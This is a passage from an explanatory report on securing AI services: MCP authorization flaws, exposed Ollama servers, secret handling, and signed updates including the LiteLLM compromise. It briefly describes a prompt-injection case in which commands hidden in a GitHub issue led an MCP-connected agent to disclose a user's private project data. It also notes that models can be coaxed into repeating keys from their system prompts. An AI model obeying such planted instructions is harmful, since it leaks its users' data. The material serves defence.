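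Clients that follow the OAuth rules must name the server they want a token for. Servers that follow them must reject tokens issued for other servers and must not pass a client's token on to another service. Clients must also use PKCE, and under the Model Context Protocol's November 2025 text they must refuse to continue if the authorization server does not advertise support for it. Client ID Metadata Documents are recommended. Automatic registration still works but is deprecated, so new software should not adopt it. The maintainers have promised at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so automatic registration should remain part of the protocol until at least July 2027.

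The July 2026 version also addresses mix-up attacks, which can arise when one client uses many servers. In these attacks, the client misidentifies the authorization server that sent a code and sends a genuine code to an attacker's server. The new check has the client record the expected sender before the login starts and compare it with the name in the response. In announcing the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) described the check as a low-effort defence against a type of attack more common in MCP than elsewhere. The protection is incomplete because authorization servers are only encouraged to include their names. If a server neither includes its name nor advertises that it will, the client continues with the login.

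Under another rule, when an agent needs more permissions partway through a task, the client requests a new token that combines the scopes it asked for earlier with the new ones. This keeps the agent from losing permissions it still needs, but during a long task the token can come to cover much more than the current step requires.

Companies can also use enterprise-managed authorization, an optional extension described in Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, so that employees do not have to approve each connection on a separate consent page, as they normally would. The employee logs in to the AI application through the company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins. When the application needs to use an MCP server, it requests a signed statement from the identity provider that the employee may do so. The identity provider checks company policy before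 issuing the statement, which the application then exchanges for an access token.

This makes it easier to remove access when someone leaves. According to the documentation, revocation takes effect immediately, although a server that checks only a token's signature and expiry date could presumably still accept a token issued before the revocation. The extension is off by default. Model Context Protocol's blog describes it as stable, but WorkOS, a company that sells login software, noted that the internet standard it builds on was still a draft in May 2026.

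### What the measurements found

Zhou's team also measured how remote MCP servers handle logins. The team used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, to collect 28,715 possible servers. A script then tried to open an MCP connection to each, and 7,973 responded as live servers. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found that all but one were MCP servers.

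| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The 40.55% figure counts open servers whether or not they expose sensitive data. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of these servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database that anyone could query, with more than 5,000 records including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The paper does not give the size of the selection, so readers can't estimate how many of the 3,233 servers expose something important.

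The team then tested only 119 of the 2,428 OAuth servers in depth. Its method needed automatic registration, which 1,118 servers advertised. The team excluded 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to need no login, 7 that responded without any user interaction, and 573 that it could not test. Of the untestable servers, 316 were behind strict company access controls, 207 had connection or other technical failures, and 50 did not support automatic registration after all.

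All 119 servers had at least one confirmed flaw, and 39 had flaws in three or more of the four categories.

| Category | Flaw | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic registration | Anonymous clients can register any redirect address | 114 |
| | Server accepts client identifiers that nobody registered | 12 |
| Delegation to another service | PKCE protects the first login but not the second | 12 |
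| | Routing information is open to tampering | 7 |
| Clients on users' machines | PKCE can be left out or weakened | 81 |
| | Consent page does not show where the code will go | 72 |
| General OAuth errors | Loose checks on the redirect address | 28 |
| | A one-time code works more than once | 6 |
| | Weak protection against forged login requests | 3 |

The paper reports a total of 325 flaws, but these counts add up to 335. The discrepancy does not affect the finding that every server had a flaw.

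The most common flaw is open registration, which lets anyone register any redirect address. It is also one of the more serious, because an attacker can have the authorization server send codes to the attacker. The victim still has to open a link and approve the request, but the login page is genuine. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the login. By the researchers' own count, open registration affects more servers than missing PKCE enforcement, although they suggest that enforcing PKCE would remove the most prevalent single flaw. Fixing open registration requires restrictions on redirect addresses.

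The affected services included tools for managing databases, editing documents and reading software error reports. The team tested with its own accounts and did not take over anyone else's. Its reports to vendors led to nine CVEs (public identifiers for known vulnerabilities), seven of which concerned open registration.

These rates may not apply to every MCP server. The 119 tested servers are about 5% of the OAuth servers, and the researchers selected them partly because they supported automatic registration, the feature with the most common flaw. Among the OAuth servers, 1,310 did not advertise this feature. The researchers also excluded servers behind strict company controls, which may be better protected. The search engines miss many servers on private networks.

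The counts for individual flaws are more useful than the finding that every server had at least one, since one minor flaw is enough to qualify. A missing address on a consent page is much less serious than an authorization server that sends codes to strangers. OAuth has long been hard to implement correctly, and MCP has spread it to many new developers. In an earlier study cited by Zhou et al., 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

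The security company Censys scanned the internet for MCP servers at around the same time. Its *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 services on 28 April 2026 that listed their functions without asking for a login, almost four times as many as Zhou's team found. Censys' method differed from the team's in that it ran its own scan, and it often found several services at one internet address, in one case 177. The 12,520 figure covers only open services, so it does not show what share of MCP servers lack a login. By 6 May Censys had more than 21,000 MCP servers in its dataset, but it had started collecting only on 24 April, so much of the increase may reflect better scanning.

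About 90 of the services offered tools with names such as "run_command", which suggests that a stranger could control the machine. Censys did not try to use the tools. Some may be dummies, and others may require a credential when called. One server that seemed to expose many API keys was probably a decoy or a fabricated test.

The report also states that 89.4% of the services used the latest stable version of MCP, which it gives as 26 March 2025. Two newer versions had appeared by then, in June and November 2025, and the company's own table lists 219 services that used one of them. The figures suggest that most open servers were two versions behind, but this may also be wrong. In these versions of MCP, the client proposes a version when it connects, and a server that supports that version agrees to use it. If the scanner proposed the March 2025 version, a fully updated server could have answered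 with that version.

### Delegation through several services

Many MCP servers, including 81 of the 119 that Zhou's team tested, connect to another service on the user's behalf, such as a document store or a code repository. MCP forbids the server from forwarding the token it received, so the server has to obtain a second token from the other service and make sure that both belong to the same user. South noted in 2025 that MCP had not yet standardised how a server should log in to the service behind it, so developers often built their own solutions.

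This arrangement can produce a "confused deputy", a program with broad access that someone with less access can use to exceed their own permissions. The all-access database account in the insurance example carries this risk because the database checks that account's permissions, not the handler's.

Each step should pass on no more permission than the next one needs. The assistant's token should cover only actions that the handler may take, the company allows the assistant to take, and the task requires. If the handler may read and edit 2,000 files, the assistant may only read, and the task concerns one customer, the token should allow the assistant only to read that customer's file. If the assistant asks another agent to translate a letter, that agent needs the letter but no access to the database.

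It can also be difficult to tell who made a request. The OpenID Foundation group describes a request that passes from a person to a personal agent, then to a specialised agent, and finally to an outside service. That service may be able to identify only the specialised agent, because current token formats do not cleanly record the whole chain.

A simpler problem is that some organisations let agents use a human's login. The group's members reported that some insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, so the agents' decisions appear in the logs as the adjusters' own. These anecdotes do not show how common the practice is, but they explain why the group's main recommendation is to give each agent its own identity, linked to the person or organisation it acts for. Members had also seen companies store ag ​ents' tokens that lasted four months. The group recommends that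 most tokens expire within minutes, although an agent on a long task then needs a secure way to renew them.

### A valid token and what the user wanted

Even if every step works, a valid token does not prove that the user wants the requested action. Suppose the claims database receives a request to delete a file, with a token that comes from the right authorization server, names this database, has not expired and includes permission to delete files for this handler. The token shows that the handler, or the company, once allowed the assistant to delete files, but not that the handler wants to delete this one.

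With conventional software, what the program is permitted to do is closer to what the user wants, because the user usually clicks a button for a particular action. An agent has to interpret instructions, which may include a long email thread or a scanned invoice. South points out that such material contains no explicit, machine-readable signal of consent. If a user writes "clean up the duplicates", the agent may use a valid token to delete a file that the user would have kept.

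An attacker can also give an agent instructions through prompt injection, which means hiding commands in text that the agent will read. According to Censys, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in May 2025 by placing commands in an issue report on GitHub, a site where developers share code. An agent connected to GitHub through MCP read the report and disclosed information about its user's private projects. The attacker did not need to steal a token, because the agent already had legitimate access.

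One defence is to ask the user before important actions. In the July 2026 version of MCP, a server can respond to a request by asking for confirmation, and the client then repeats the request with the answer. Supabase, a database company, said this would let its tools ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server still relies on the client to put the question to a person. If the questions come too often, people will approve them without reading them, as they do with consent pages. It is probably best to keep confirmations for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, and to limit the agent's permissions for everything else.

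### Standards for agent identity

NIST has started work on AI agents but has not finished any guidance on their identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need, how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how to tie those actions to a human's approval. They proposed a project that would use commercial products to demonstrate existing standards, including OAuth and MCP.

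The proposal covers agents that organisations run themselves. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not help an insurer decide whether to trust a customer's personal agent. It also excludes systems that only retrieve documents for a model to use in its answers.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November talk by a co-author of the paper, reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and still invites more. (The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI".) NIST separately asked for advice on securing agents. Technology Policy Institute (2026) found a consensus in those filings that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several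 filings came from companies that sell identity or security products and stand to gain from new requirements.

Experts disagree somewhat about how much has to change. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that MCP needs no fundamentally new model, because companies have managed similar problems with OAuth for years. South agrees that OAuth works well when one organisation controls both the agents and the services, but expects difficulties when agents cross organisational boundaries, work for long periods without supervision or serve several people at once. The OpenID Foundation group proposes signed, shared records of which organisations, tools and keys to trust across those boundaries. It gives OpenID Federation, one of the foundation's own standards, as an example, and acknowledges that this approach would not stop prompt injection.

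## How AI services are set up and left exposed

A good login does not help if strangers can reach the model server directly. A company that rents access to a model leaves most of the work of preventing this to the model's developer. Many organisations and hobbyists instead download model weights and run them on their own machines, so they have to configure the server themselves.

Ollama, a free program for running models, is by far the most common choice in published scans of the internet. It accepts requests on port 11434. A port is a number that separates the programs sharing one network address. According to *Probllama*, a 2024 report from the cloud security company Wiz, Ollama has no built-in login.

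### 127.0.0.1 and 0.0.0.0

The person who configures a server program chooses which network address it accepts connections on. Most computers have several addresses. One of them is always 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which refers to the computer itself. Suppose the insurance company runs its own model server, which also has the address 10.0.0.5 on the office network and 203.0.113.8 on the internet.

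| Ollama listens on | Programs on the same machine | Other office computers | The internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127.0.0.1 | Can connect | Cannot connect | Cannot connect |
| 10.0.0.5 | Can connect | Can connect | Cannot connect |
| 0.0.0.0 | Can connect | Can connect | Can connect, unless a firewall blocks it |

The address 0.0.0.0 is a wildcard that stands for every address a machine has, including any it gets later, such as when a laptop joins a hotel's Wi-Fi. Tenable's *DISA STIG Docker Enterprise 2.x Linux Unix v2r2.audit*, a set of automated checks based on US defence rules, requires operators to pick a specific address instead. Firewalls and intrusion detection often screen only the connection meant for outside traffic, so a wildcard can let requests in through a connection they don't screen.

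A server that listens on 0.0.0.0 may still be unreachable from outside. Home routers usually put several machines behind one public address, and outsiders cannot start a connection to any of them unless the owner sets up forwarding. This accidental protection is weaker under IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, because it has enough addresses to give each device its own. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, scanned IPv6 networks in 73 countries and regions and confirmed one exposed Ollama server among 281.9 million devices. Those devices were mostly routers, which rarely run AI models, so the result gives almost no indication of how many servers are exposed elsewhere.

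On a shared machine, even a service that listens only on 127.0.0.1 needs a login, because every other user and program on that machine can still connect to it.

### A safe set-up, step by step

An administrator at the insurance company could set up the server like this:

1. Keep the model server on 127.0.0.1.
2. Put a gateway in front of it. The gateway accepts requests from the network, checks the credential that comes with each one, and forwards only the valid ones to the model server.
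3. Encrypt connections to the gateway with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. On an unencrypted HTTP connection, anyone along the route can read the customer's file and copy the application's key.
4. Run the model server, the gateway and the application under separate accounts, each with only the access it needs. The model server has to read the weights, but it has no reason to read the claims database.
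5. Restrict what the gateway passes on. The application needs answers from the model and should not be able to delete or replace the model.
6. Connect only the tools that the assistant needs, with narrow permissions. A search tool can use a database account that reads claims but cannot change them.
7. Log every request at the gateway, with the time, the credential and the result. Without a login, the model server cannot tell who sent a request.
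8. Remove anything left over from testing, such as debugging pages, programming notebooks and automatically generated API documentation.
9. Try to connect from outside, over both IPv4 and IPv6. Port 11434 should not respond, and the gateway should refuse a request that has no credential.

Several of these steps are easy to get wrong. Ollama's *FAQ* includes a sample configuration for nginx, a program that can serve as a gateway. The sample accepts unencrypted connections on port 80 and forwards all of them without requiring a login, so an operator who copies it exactly lets everyone in. The same page gives commands for ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel, two tunnelling services that make a local server reachable from the internet without changing its listening address. An auditor who finds 127.0.0.1 in the configuration therefore still needs step 9 to find out whether the server is private.

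Another common mistake is to protect the web page but not the API behind it. Many people install Open WebUI, a chat page, on top of Ollama. A login on the chat page achieves little if Ollama's API port, 11434, is open on the same machine, because an attacker can bypass the page and connect to the port directly. Xie and colleagues warn operators about this and recommend treating a model server's interfaces as sensitive management services, not as ordinary web pages.

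Wiz's report shows why separate accounts matter. Its researchers found a flaw, CVE-2024-37032, in how Ollama downloaded models. Ollama can fetch a model from any registry (a server that distributes models), and the registry supplies a list of the model's files with a hash for each. Ollama used each hash to name the stored file but did not check that it was a hash. An attacker could supply a file path instead and make Ollama write to any location its account was allowed to change.

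The container version of Ollama, a package that includes everything the program needs, ran the server as root, the account with unrestricted rights. This let the researchers overwrite a system file that lists extra code for each new program to load, and so run their own code. A restricted account would have blocked this route, but Wiz mentions a different method for servers that do not run as root. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.1.34.

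### Storing and replacing secrets

This set-up depends on secrets such as the application's key for the gateway, the database password and the TLS certificate's private key. Criterion 8 of the Swiss label forbids writing such secrets into source code, and criterion 10 requires secure processes for managing them. The Swiss Digital Initiative names no method for storing or rotating them, so the provider has to choose one and the auditor has to judge it.

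Source code is a bad place for secrets because many people get copies of it. Developers keep it on laptops, send it to contractors and sometimes publish it. Deleting a key from the current version does not help much, since version-control systems keep the old versions. Once a key has been in shared code, the safe response is to cancel it. Anyone who downloads a container image can also search it for keys that a developer copied in.

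Larger operators usually keep secrets in a secrets manager, a service that stores them encrypted, releases each one only to the programs that need it, and records every release. The application fetches its key when it starts, but must first authenticate to the secrets manager. Cloud platforms help by confirming the identity of the machine the application runs on. A small operator can use a file that only the application's own account can read, which is another reason to have separate accounts. Many operators pass secrets in environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. This keeps the secrets out of the code, but error reports and debugging pages sometimes print these variables.

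AI services have their own places where keys are stored, including the model's system prompt and add-ons that call outside services. A key in the system prompt is not safe, because a user may get the model to repeat it.

To replace a key without an interruption, the operator needs a list of the programs that use it. Otherwise, cancelling the old key may break a program that everyone had forgotten, such as a billing script. If the service shows when each key was last used, the operator can wait until programs have stopped using the old key before cancelling it. After a leak, the operator should cancel the key immediately, even though some programs will stop working, because the thief can use the key until it is cancelled.

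Wiz recalls discovering in 2023 that AI researchers at Microsoft had accidentally leaked 38 terabytes of data. The researchers had published a link on GitHub so that others could download AI models, but the link contained an access token for the whole storage account. Anyone with the link could read, change and delete files in the account without a password, and the token was not due to expire until 2051. A token with a narrower scope would have prevented most of the exposure, and an earlier expiry date would have ended it sooner.

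### How many servers answer strangers

*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, by Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), is the largest published survey of self-hosted AI services. They used FOFA, one of the search engines used for the MCP measurements in the previous section, and had found 320,102 publicly reachable services by 20 April 2025. The services span 15 frameworks, which are programs for running models or building applications on them.

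Of these services, 129,811 (over 40%) used plain HTTP. The true share may well be higher. Ollama's own server uses HTTP. The researchers found 155,423 Ollama services, mainly by looking for Ollama's usual port, but they report only about 32,000 services without TLS on that port. Missing data could explain the difference.

Many of the services in the total may have nothing to do with language models, because it includes 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming environment, and 4,526 services built with FastAPI, a general toolkit for web APIs. There are also fewer separate operators than services, since one web domain accounted for 6,206 services on two network addresses.

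A service can be public and still be secure, so the team also checked which ones would respond to a stranger. From the frameworks' documentation it collected 158 endpoints, the addresses at which an API offers particular functions. It then sent requests without credentials to a sample of services from 13 of the frameworks. These are some of the results:

| Framework | Services found | Sample | Responded | Response rate |
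|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 309 | 80.47% |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 381 | 2 | 0.52% |
| Jan | 28,445 | 380 | 5 | 1.32% |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 379 | 53 | 13.98% |
| ComfyUI | 15,219 | 375 | 42 | 11.20% |
| Gradio | 9,729 | 370 | 60 | 16.22% |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 362 | 10 | 2.76% |

The Ollama figure comes from only 384 servers, so it may be slightly off by chance. For a random sample of size *n* with response rate *p*, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 309/384 and *n* = 384, this is about 4 percentage points. The response rate among all the Ollama servers that the team found was therefore probably between 76.5% and 84.4%, or about 119,000 to 131,000 servers.

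This range accounts only for random sampling error, not for decoys or mistakes in FOFA's data. The percentage for Open WebUI is less certain than it looks, because two responses are so few that they would also be consistent with a true rate of nearly 2%.

Applying each framework's response rate to all of its services in this data gives an estimate of roughly 133,000 open model servers, about 94% of which ran Ollama.

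Of the 384 Ollama servers, 75.26% responded to a request to list their models, but only 57.29% responded to requests to generate text. By the same calculation, about 81,000 to 97,000 servers would generate text for a stranger, which is a better estimate of how many someone could use at the owner's expense. The endpoint for deleting models responded on 28.39% of the 384 servers. This does not establish that a stranger could have deleted anything, because Hou and colleagues say they sent only harmless, read-only requests.

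The Jupyter result is less serious than it looks. An open notebook is dangerous because it can run any code its user types, but the only endpoint that responded returns the version number. None of the 13 endpoints for managing sessions responded.

### Why a later count does not show growth

In January 2026, *Silent Brothers* reported 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, produced the study with Censys, which also ran one of the MCP scans described earlier. Wiz had found just over 1,000 exposed Ollama servers in June 2024, and Hou's team had found 155,423 in April 2025. The *Silent Brothers* count is about 13% higher than the April 2025 figure, but the three counts may not be directly comparable.

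The two figures measure different things. Hou's team took a snapshot of a search engine's records, while SentinelLABS and Censys counted every host they saw during 293 days of scanning. A server that was online for one afternoon counts as much as one that ran throughout, and 36% of the hosts appeared only once. More than half were on networks that include home internet providers, where addresses often change, so one computer may appear as several hosts. The scanning covered most of 2025, including the date of Hou's snapshot, so the two studies cannot be used as a before-and-after comparison.

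The scanners recorded 7.23 million observations in 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. On an average day they therefore found at most that many different hosts, less than a sixth of the number in Hou's snapshot. This gap doesn't show a steep decline either, because the scanners may not have covered the whole internet every day, or FOFA's records may have included servers that had already gone offline. Measuring growth would require using the same method on two dates.

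The study's more valuable finding is that some servers stay exposed for long periods. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76% of all observations. A group of 5,000 was available 87% of the time on average. These machines are the most useful to an attacker who wants free computing power for writing spam or phishing messages, because they will probably stay available.

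Over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model request actions such as a database search. SentinelLABS considers tools combined with missing logins the most severe risk it found. But the figure comes from descriptions that the servers return, and the study reports no test of actual tools. A server can advertise tool calling because its model supports it, even if no tools are connected. The share of hosts through which a stranger could reach a company's files is therefore probably much lower than 48%.

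### Does Ollama expose itself by default?

The two studies disagree about whether Ollama is publicly accessible by default. Hou and colleagues say it is. SentinelLABS says it listens on 127.0.0.1 by design and becomes public only after someone changes a setting. Ollama's documentation largely resolves the disagreement by showing that people can install the program in two ways.

Ollama's ordinary installer behaves as SentinelLABS describes. Ollama confirms that the program listens on 127.0.0.1, port 11434, unless the operator changes the OLLAMA_HOST setting. *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026), a guide from the hosting company centron, describes the same default in August 2026.

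The container version of Ollama listens on 0.0.0.0 instead. A container has its own private network and loopback address, so a server listening on 127.0.0.1 inside it would be unreachable from outside the container, even from the same computer. Listening on 0.0.0.0 does no harm until someone publishes the port, that is, connects it to a port on the host computer. The start command in *Docker*, Ollama's instructions for the container software of that name, does this with the option `-p 11434:11434`.

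That option names no host address. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* explains that, in such cases, Docker publishes the port on all of the computer's addresses and adds a firewall rule to let connections through. The page describes publishing as "insecure by default". Writing `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` instead allows only the host computer to connect. Before Docker 28.0.0, however, other computers on the same local network segment could still reach ports restricted to 127.0.0.1.

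SentinelLABS is right about the installer, and Hou's team is right about the container if the operator follows Ollama's instructions on a machine with a public address and no external firewall. Wiz had already distinguished between the installer and the container in 2024. Neither of the later studies reports how many exposed servers were containers, so it is unclear from them how many owners changed a setting and how many copied the official command.

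### What installation guidance should tell the operator

Ollama's instructions are easy to follow but leave out some of the guidance on secure installation that criterion 5 of the Swiss label calls for. The FAQ explains in two sentences how to expose Ollama on a network, but does not warn there that the API has no login. The container instructions do not mention that their command opens the port on every address. Operators would learn this only from Docker's documentation, which they have little reason to check once the copied command works.

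Other projects repeat such instructions. Drupal's *How to set up a provider*, a guide to connecting the Drupal website software to AI models, tells readers to allow traffic to port 11434 through the firewall and start Ollama on 0.0.0.0, citing Ollama's FAQ for the second step. These steps let the website reach the model when the two run on different machines, but it would be safer to allow connections only from the web server's address.

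Good guidance for a model server would tell the operator at least the following:

- which addresses and ports it opens, both for the installer and for the container;
- whether it has a login, and how to add one if it does not;
- how to encrypt connections;
- which account it runs under and which files that account needs;
- which endpoints can change or delete models;
- where it keeps its logs and secrets;
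- how to check from another network that the server is closed.

The warning should appear next to the command that creates the risk, because many people read no further than the command. Sample configurations need as much care as program code. If the nginx example in Ollama's FAQ included a login and TLS, people who copied it without much thought would get both.

When the provider of a hosted service installs the server itself, its staff need the same information. If the set-up procedure is written down, the auditor can compare the running system with it.

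### Secure defaults and the operator's responsibility

Hou's team, which studied these frameworks from outside, thinks their makers leave out a login by default mainly because they assume the program will run in a trusted local environment and want to make experiments quick. This is reasonable for one person with a laptop, because the loopback address already keeps outsiders away and a password would add a step for little benefit. Ollama does not give its reasons in the FAQ.

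Changing a default can also break systems that rely on it. When Docker tightened its network rules in version 28, it warned that some users might lose access to containers they could previously reach, and it offered a way to opt out. Docker still publishes ports on all addresses by default, which it can defend because the publishing option is meant to make a port available outside the host.

Ollama's safe listening address protects the server only until someone changes it, and people often have a legitimate reason to do so, such as using the model from a second computer. After that, nothing else keeps strangers from using the model. A login would still protect it after the change, and logging in need not be inconvenient. Jupyter generates a random token when it starts and displays a link that contains it, so the user just clicks the link.

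The measurements fit this argument but do not prove it. Ollama responded to requests from strangers far more often than Open WebUI or Jupyter did, but the programs differ in many other ways, and so do the people who run them. A better test would compare one program before and after its maker added a login.

Hou and colleagues want makers to require authentication or confirmation for sensitive functions even on a test machine. A milder rule would probably prevent most of the harm. The program could run without a login on 127.0.0.1 but not start on any other address until the operator sets a credential or explicitly turns the check off. The container would need this rule too, because it always listens on 0.0.0.0.

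Default settings alone cannot secure an AI service, because the maker does not know which data the operator will connect, who should have access, or whether a firewall exists. Hou's team therefore advises operators to treat even local interfaces as if outsiders could reach them, and to scan regularly for open interfaces.

The Swiss label places the responsibility on the service provider, whatever software the provider chose, but none of its 43 criteria mentions open ports or listening addresses. The ETSI device standard requires manufacturers to disable network interfaces that a device does not use, a rule the label did not adopt. An auditor who objects to an open model server would have to rely on the general wording of criterion 4, as with MCP servers without a login.

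## How updates are signed and checked before installation

An attacker who alters an update can compromise a server without a login or an open port, because the server runs whatever its operator installs. Software companies have long signed their updates to prevent this, but parts of an AI service can change without going through an ordinary updater.

### What an AI service updates

| Part | How a new version usually arrives | Does an ordinary updater check it? |
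|---|---|---|
| Application code | A package or container image | Yes, if the operator has set up signing |
| Libraries | A download from a public registry such as PyPI, the main source of Python packages | Partly; installers often check hashes but seldom signatures |
| Model weights | A download from a model hub or cloud storage | Often not |
| System prompt | An edit to a file or database | Only if the operator ships it with the code |
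| Filters on questions and answers | New rules, or new weights if the filter is itself a model | Depends on the form |
| Tool definitions | Files, or a live response from an MCP server | Not if another company's server sends them live |

A small change to a prompt or tool description can affect an AI service as much as new code. If someone deletes the system prompt line instructing the insurance assistant to leave medical details out of its letters, the assistant may start including them. Tool definitions are even harder to control, because an MCP server sends the model plain-text descriptions of its tools, and the server's owner can change them after the insurer has approved them.

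Criterion 6 of the Swiss label mentions only "software components". ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the AI standard also known as EN 304 223, goes further by requiring developers and operators to have tools for authenticating their assets and controlling versions. It also recommends that developers log changes to system prompts, which helps trace who made a change but does not block bad changes.

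If only some of the parts are signed, attackers can tamper with the others. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on services that sign the weights but not the templates, the files that arrange instructions and questions into the text a model reads. The signature on the weights remained valid because the attack did not change them. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature when the model runs would have prevented the attack.

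### A signed update, step by step

Suppose a supplier releases a new version of the insurer's assistant.

1. **Build.** A build server fetches the libraries and assembles the code, prompts, templates and weights.
2. **Hash.** It computes a hash of every file and writes the hashes into a list, called a manifest, along with the product's name and version.
3. **Sign.** The supplier signs the manifest with its private key, so one signature covers every file.
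4. **Publish.** The supplier uploads the files, manifest and signature. Customers should already have the public key from somewhere else.
5. **Download.** The insurer's updater fetches everything.
6. **Verify.** The updater checks the signature and confirms that it comes from the expected supplier. It then recomputes each hash and compares it with the manifest, and checks that the name and version are the ones it asked for.
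7. **Install.** If every check passes, the updater installs the new version and keeps a copy of the old one.
8. **Roll back.** If the new version misbehaves, the operator restores the old one. EN 304 223 recommends that operators be able to return to a known good state.

The verification step must fail closed, meaning that the updater refuses to install an update if anything prevents the check. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. An updater that only prints a warning when the signature is missing offers no protection against this. Failing closed does let the same attacker stop the service from starting, but Kliukovkin considers this the right trade-off.

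Many operators don't verify weights at all. In the most common setup of KServe, an open-source system for running models, each new copy of a service downloads the weights from storage when it starts and doesn't verify them. Saving time is a poor reason to skip this check. In a test by Kliukovkin, a KServe contributor, downloading 140 GB, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters, took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing it in a second pass after the download added 53%, or almost 20 minutes. The test used one machine with storage close by, so times will differ on other systems, but hashing during the download should still be faster on most of them. Kliukovkin has proposed adding such checks to KServe, and the proposal was still under review in July 2026.

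Someone could also change the files after they are checked but before they are used. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, therefore advises verifying a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets an application call models from many providers through one interface. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) reports that it is downloaded over 95 million times a month. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the package.

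The attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities, which LiteLLM's developers used in the automated system that tested and released their code. According to Akamai (2026), a group called TeamPCP reportedly used a stolen access token on 19 March to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's add-on for GitHub. A version tag is a name such as "v1" that points to a particular state of the code, and whoever controls the project can point it to a different one.

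LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer believe their release system then ran a compromised version of Trivy because it was not set to use a specific version (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). All steps of the release process shared one environment, so the compromised scanner could read the long-lived passwords and publishing tokens stored there. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) likewise traces the malicious releases to an API token exposed through Trivy.

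On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and version 1.82.8 soon after. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 included a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so even a program that did not use LiteLLM could set off the malware. Some victims had LiteLLM only because another package they used, such as a framework for building agents, depended on it.

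A hash that came with the package would not have helped, because the attackers controlled both. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8 PyPI package*, a public report of the problem, notes that the package's file list gave the correct SHA-256 hash for the malicious file. EN 304 223 requires developers to release hashes of model components so that others can verify their authenticity, but it leaves the same gap because it does not require the hashes to reach users by a separate route.

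Several other checks would have done better:

| Check | Would it have stopped the malicious versions? |
|---|---|
| Hash list inside the package | No |
| Signature made with a key kept in the same release environment | Probably not, since the attackers could have taken the key too |
| Fixed version, with a hash recorded before the attack | Yes, until the operator chose to update |
| Waiting a day before installing any new release | Yes, because PyPI had quarantined both versions by then |
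| Proof that the official release process built the file | Yes, if the installer refused files without it |
| Fixing Trivy to a known hash | Probably, by preventing the theft of the credentials |

Pinning a dependency to an exact version and recording its hash has the best evidence in its favour, because LiteLLM's official Docker image used pinned dependencies and escaped the attack. The hash matters because, until July 2026, someone with stolen credentials could add a new file to an old release on PyPI, and a user who had pinned only the version number might have received it. According to its blog, quoted in Willison (2026), PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. It knew of no attack that had used this method.

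Waiting a day works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. It also delays security fixes, so operators need a way to make exceptions.

Proof that a file came from the official release process relies on trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a particular automated process that authenticates with short-lived credentials. The process can attach an attestation, a signed statement of where the file came from. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* discusses an attack that uploaded malicious releases directly to PyPI, and argues that users who had recorded earlier attestations would have noticed something odd about the new files. To avoid this, an attacker would have to take over the release process itself, which is harder than using a stolen token.

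Dholakia and Jaff said after the attack that LiteLLM would separate its release steps, move to short-lived credentials and wait before adopting new versions of third-party packages. LiteLLM has also begun signing its Docker images. Its instructions recommend fetching the public key from a URL that contains a specific commit hash, because a version tag could later point to a different key.

These checks help only if somebody runs them, and developers now leave much of this work to AI coding assistants. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested six models, three of them frontier models. The assistants opened signatures, attestations or similar records in 16 of 2,114 trials and never verified them, even when the records were forged. The study concludes that the software around the model should run the check before every installation. Automatic checks make sense for human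 developers too, since nobody has to remember to run them.

### The Update Framework

A valid signature does not prove that an update is the latest version. Suppose the supplier fixed a security hole in version 14 of its assistant, but an attacker who controls the download server offers the insurer version 12. The supplier signed version 12, so its signature is valid, and the insurer installs a version that still has the hole. This is called a rollback attack. In a freeze attack, the server keeps offering version 14 after version 15 has come out, so the insurer never learns of the newer fix.

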